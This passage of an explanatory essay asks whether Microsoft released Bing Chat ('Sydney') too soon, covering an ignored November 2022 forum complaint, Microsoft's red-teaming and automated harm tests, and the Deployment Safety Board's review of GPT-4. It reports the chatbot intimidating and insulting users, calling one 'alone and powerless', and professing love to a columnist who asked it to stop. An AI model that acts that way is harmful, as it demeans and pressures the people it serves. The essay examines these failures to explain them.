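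In February 2024, Microsoft still listed the limit on turns as its safeguard against conversational drift. *Transparency Note for Microsoft Copilot (for individuals)* (2026), its November 2026 guide, includes neither the limit nor the term "conversational drift" in its list of safeguards. The model still receives the conversation history along with its hidden instructions, but filters now check both that history and the newest message before the model replies. If they detect a risk of suicide or self-harm, Copilot ends the conversation and gives the user crisis contacts. In other long sessions, it may suggest taking a break.

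## Whether the chatbot was released too soon

Microsoft added the turn cap, the tagged inputs and the revised instructions only after the public had talked with Sydney. Critics asked why the company had not found the problem before the launch. Within two weeks, they had evidence that a user had described a very similar problem on Microsoft's website the previous November.

### The pressure to launch

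OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. When Microsoft presented the new Bing about ten weeks later, ChatGPT had more than 100 million users. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and Bing had long been a distant second to Google in search. A search engine that could hold a conversation gave Microsoft its best chance in years to win users from Google, but Google was preparing its own chatbot, Bard.

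Microsoft launched Bing Chat ten weeks after ChatGPT came out, but its work on the product had started earlier. It had been testing a chatbot under the name Sydney since late 2020, and its work with GPT-4 began in the late summer of 2022, before ChatGPT existed. ChatGPT's success explains the launch date better than it explains the product, because every extra month of testing was now a month in which users could settle on ChatGPT or on whatever Google released.

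In June 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to move slowly in putting GPT-4 into Bing, because it might take time to reduce the model's inaccurate and strange responses. The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing* and Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* relayed the story. If the report is right, OpenAI had told Microsoft to expect odd behavior, which fits poorly with the surprise Roose noticed when he described his conversation to Microsoft.

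The warning is still weaker evidence than it looks. "Strange responses" could describe behavior much milder than a declaration of love. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want a slower Bing rollout, because Bing competed with ChatGPT for users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined Scott on *Hard Fork* in launch week, which does not suggest he thought the launch was reckless.

### The complaint of November 2022

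On 23 November 2022, 76 days before the launch, a user named Deepa Gupta posted on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot called Sydney. Mollman (2023) retold the exchange for Fortune in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*. The chatbot "became rude" after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, it answered that no one would listen and added, "You are alone and powerless." When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, it called the attempt futile and described Gupta as "either delusional or paranoid". Another user wrote on the forum that the bot should be removed or completely fixed, according to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney*.

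Ben Schmidt, a vice president at the data-mapping firm Nomic, drew attention to the thread on 20 February 2023. He thought Microsoft had tested the chatbot in India and Indonesia before releasing it in the United States. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, wrote that he first took the thread for a hoax, because it would have been "too crazy, and too embarrassing" for Microsoft to have known and gone ahead. He then concluded that it was real.

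Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, and Microsoft did not comment when asked. But the date makes a fake less likely, because Gupta posted the replies almost three months before the first stories about Sydney, so nobody could have modeled them on those stories.

The complaint would have prepared Microsoft for some of February's incidents better than for others. It describes a chatbot that turned on a user who challenged it, and got worse when the user threatened to expose it. Sydney responded similarly to Marvin von Hagen after he published its rules, and to the user who corrected it about the *Avatar* film. Nothing in the exchange suggests that the chatbot would profess love and refuse to drop the subject, as it did with Roose. An engineer who read the thread in November would have had good reason to investigate Sydney's hostility, but much less reason to test how it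 would behave after an hour of talk about feelings.

A customer service representative answering for Microsoft replied to the complaint, "I'm not quite sure I understand your post," and asked whether it concerned Bing. There is no sign that the complaint went any further. Parakhin tweeted in February, according to Semafor, that Sydney had run in several markets for a year without a single complaint of this kind. He later conceded that his team had missed some.

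Given Parakhin's correction, it is more likely that Microsoft overlooked the complaint than that it hid it. But the correction also weakens his original argument that a year without complaints showed the chatbot behaved well. A lack of complaints is evidence of good behavior only if complaints could reach the people running the trial. A user had complained on Microsoft's own forum, and the person whose job was to answer did not recognize the product. Microsoft could have fixed that before the launch by sending its support staff a short note.

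Semafor excused executives for not reading forum posts, but found it "bewildering" that they missed such familiar flaws. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that began posting racist and sexist messages, and took it offline in less than a day. According to Mollman, Scott said on *Hard Fork* in February 2023 that after Tay the company had to solve such problems to avoid repeating them.

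Microsoft had prepared to some extent for the sort of abuse that led it to shut down Tay. Bing Chat had a rule against hurtful jokes about groups of people. But Microsoft seems to have prepared less thoroughly for the chatbot insulting its users than for users trying to make it insult other people.

### Microsoft's defense

Microsoft's answer was that it had tested the chatbot extensively, and that testing could go only so far before ordinary people used it.

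Microsoft described the tests in its April 2023 paper on Bing's safeguards. In the late summer of 2022, it began working with OpenAI to study a version of GPT-4 with no added protections. This included red teaming, in which experts deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Microsoft wrote that the "specific intention" was to produce harmful responses and find ways to misuse the model. Another team of experts then ran many rounds of red teaming on the Bing product before the preview opened. Other testers looked for weaknesses without acting as attackers.

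Microsoft also built a partly automated test, which worked in four steps:

1. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might lead to a particular kind of harmful content.
2. A second chatbot played a user, following a template, and talked to Bing.
3. GPT-4 labeled the resulting conversations as harmful or harmless. Its guidelines came from those that expert linguists use for such work, and Microsoft revised them until the model's labels largely agreed with people's.
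4. Microsoft used the labels to calculate a score for how well Bing avoided harmful content.

The company could repeat the test whenever it changed the product. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that much of the work on Bing's potential harms was "without precedent".

Microsoft wrote on 15 February that building such a product "can't be done solely in the lab". Scott went further in an interview with Roose that day, calling what Roose had found "impossible to discover in the lab". On 21 February, Microsoft said more cautiously that internal testing would not typically turn up such long chats.

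The April paper explains the reasoning behind these statements. Users would have "millions of different kinds of conversations", and whether a reply was harmful could depend on everything that came before it. Microsoft therefore counted the waitlist among its safeguards. A limited number of people would run into the faults, and the company would try to fix them before letting everyone else in.

### What testing could have found

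This argument is sound for rare faults. Suppose a chatbot goes badly wrong in one conversation out of 10,000. A team that tries 500 conversations has only about a 5 percent chance of seeing the fault, while a million users who each have one conversation will see it about 100 times. No company can afford enough testers to match that number of conversations.

A fault that is common under particular conditions is easier to find. Suppose the chatbot goes wrong in one out of every 20 long, personal conversations. Testers who held 60 such conversations would have a 95 percent chance of finding the fault. At two hours each, the conversations would take one tester three weeks of work.

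Sydney looks more like the second case. Roose found it in one evening, without special access or technical tricks, and Ben Thompson had found it in a session of the same length. Nobody has published how often this happened, and other people may have spent two dull hours with Bing Chat and written nothing about them. Even so, "impossible" was the wrong word for a discovery that took a columnist one evening. If the replies in Gupta's post are genuine, they also count against that word, because they show that a small trial could bring out the hostility months earlier.

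"Not typically" is easier to defend, but it is still an admission about how Microsoft tested. Long conversations are not hard to arrange, since the company's simulated users could presumably have kept talking for as long as Microsoft wanted. The most likely reason they did not is that Microsoft thought of Bing Chat as a way to search. Someone looking for a television or a hotel asks a few questions and leaves, and testers imitating such people would have had similarly short conversations.

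Microsoft may also have tested for the wrong things. The new measures it listed in April covered harmful content, jailbreaks (attempts to get around a chatbot's rules) and statements unsupported by search results. The reply about a deadly virus would have failed a check for harmful content. But a grader checking for slurs, instructions for violence or false claims about the world could have passed "I'm in love with you". That statement was alarming because Roose had repeatedly asked the chatbot to stop, which a grader would have noticed only by judging the whole exchange. Microsoft listed these measures after two months of daily changes, so its tests at launch may have been even cruder.

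The same paper says that Microsoft learned about the trouble with very long chats "during the preview period". That supports the company's claim that it did not knowingly release a chatbot that would behave as Sydney did with Roose, but it is weaker evidence against the charge that the company released the chatbot too soon.

### A test or a release

By 15 February, Microsoft's limited preview had testers in 169 countries. The company did run the preview as a test in some ways. It required people to sign in with a Microsoft account, which allowed it to act against abuse, and its engineers changed the product based on what they learned.

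But Microsoft had also presented the product as the new version of a search engine that people already used. Whether the preview was a test depends less on the number of countries involved than on what the users knew. A tester has been told that the chatbot may turn hostile and has agreed to help find out when. The person who asked Bing for *Avatar* showtimes wanted to see a film, and for users like that the preview was a release.

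Microsoft could have narrowed this difference by telling people more. Semafor pointed out that the company did not at first reveal that it had tested the chatbot in India, or what it had learned there. It argued that Microsoft's own principle of transparency required at least that much. Semafor wanted companies to talk loudly about their products' shortcomings, but it did not call for Microsoft to withdraw the chatbot. Publicizing the chatbot's flaws would have taken little engineering time, though a prominent warning about insults would have spoiled the launch.

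As a way of finding faults, the February preview worked much better than the trial in India. Gupta's complaint went unrecognized on a forum, while Microsoft acted within days of Roose's conversation, in large part because the February testers included journalists with large audiences. A company cannot count on a front-page story about every fault, and an ordinary user who had the same conversation as Roose might have got the same response as Gupta.

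The ethics consultant Reid Blackman doubted that companies would hold back on their own. In a Times opinion piece quoted by Semafor, he called it "a hopeless strategy at scale" to expect costly restraint that the law does not require, and he asked for new laws. Microsoft's competition with Google supports his argument. Delaying Bing Chat by six months would have benefited users everywhere, but Microsoft alone would have borne the losses.

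### The safety board and the trial in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a voluntary check, a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed powerful new models before release. Microsoft later wrote that the companies had set up the board's processes in 2021. It said that models above agreed capability levels required a review before their first release or later deployment, and that GPT-4 had gone through one.

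Accounts published since then indicate that GPT-4 reached users in India before that review. The Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey described the trial in a March 2025 article drawn from her book about OpenAI. Her account concerns why OpenAI's board of directors, a separate body from the safety board, dismissed Altman for a few days in November 2023. According to the summary in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, the directors had two complaints about the safety board that are easy to run together:

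- In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. One of the directors, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one.
- Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors.

In this account, the safety board is known to have approved only an enhancement to the model. It had not approved the Indian test, and it was Altman who failed to inform the directors. Windows Central, also summarizing the Journal's reporting, called the test a major breach of confidence.

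Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who had worked on preparing for more advanced AI, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. She confirmed that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the safety board had evaluated it, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026).

Her testimony makes Microsoft's earlier explanation look incomplete. In February 2023 the company said Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature "based on earlier models" that it had begun testing in India in late 2020. That may accurately describe how the trials began, but it leaves out the later use of GPT-4. If GPT-4 was already running in India on 23 November 2022, Gupta was complaining about an early version of the model Roose talked to, and Microsoft had a much more relevant warning than its statement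 implied. None of these accounts dates the GPT-4 test precisely enough to show whether it had begun by then.

They also do not show that the February launch itself lacked approval, or that a review would have prevented it. A board looking for dangerous capabilities might well have approved a rude chatbot. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Campbell herself said the model was not a huge risk. She objected to the precedent, saying the company needed safety processes "we know are being followed reliably" as the technology grew more powerful.

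Roose and Newton interviewed Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at a live taping of *Hard Fork* in San Francisco. The interview came out on 12 June 2026, a month after Campbell's testimony. The notes to The New York Times' *‘Hard Fork’ Live, Part 1* (2026) mention Nadella's use of AI, the future of software developers and a new business model for Xbox, but not the launch of Bing Chat.
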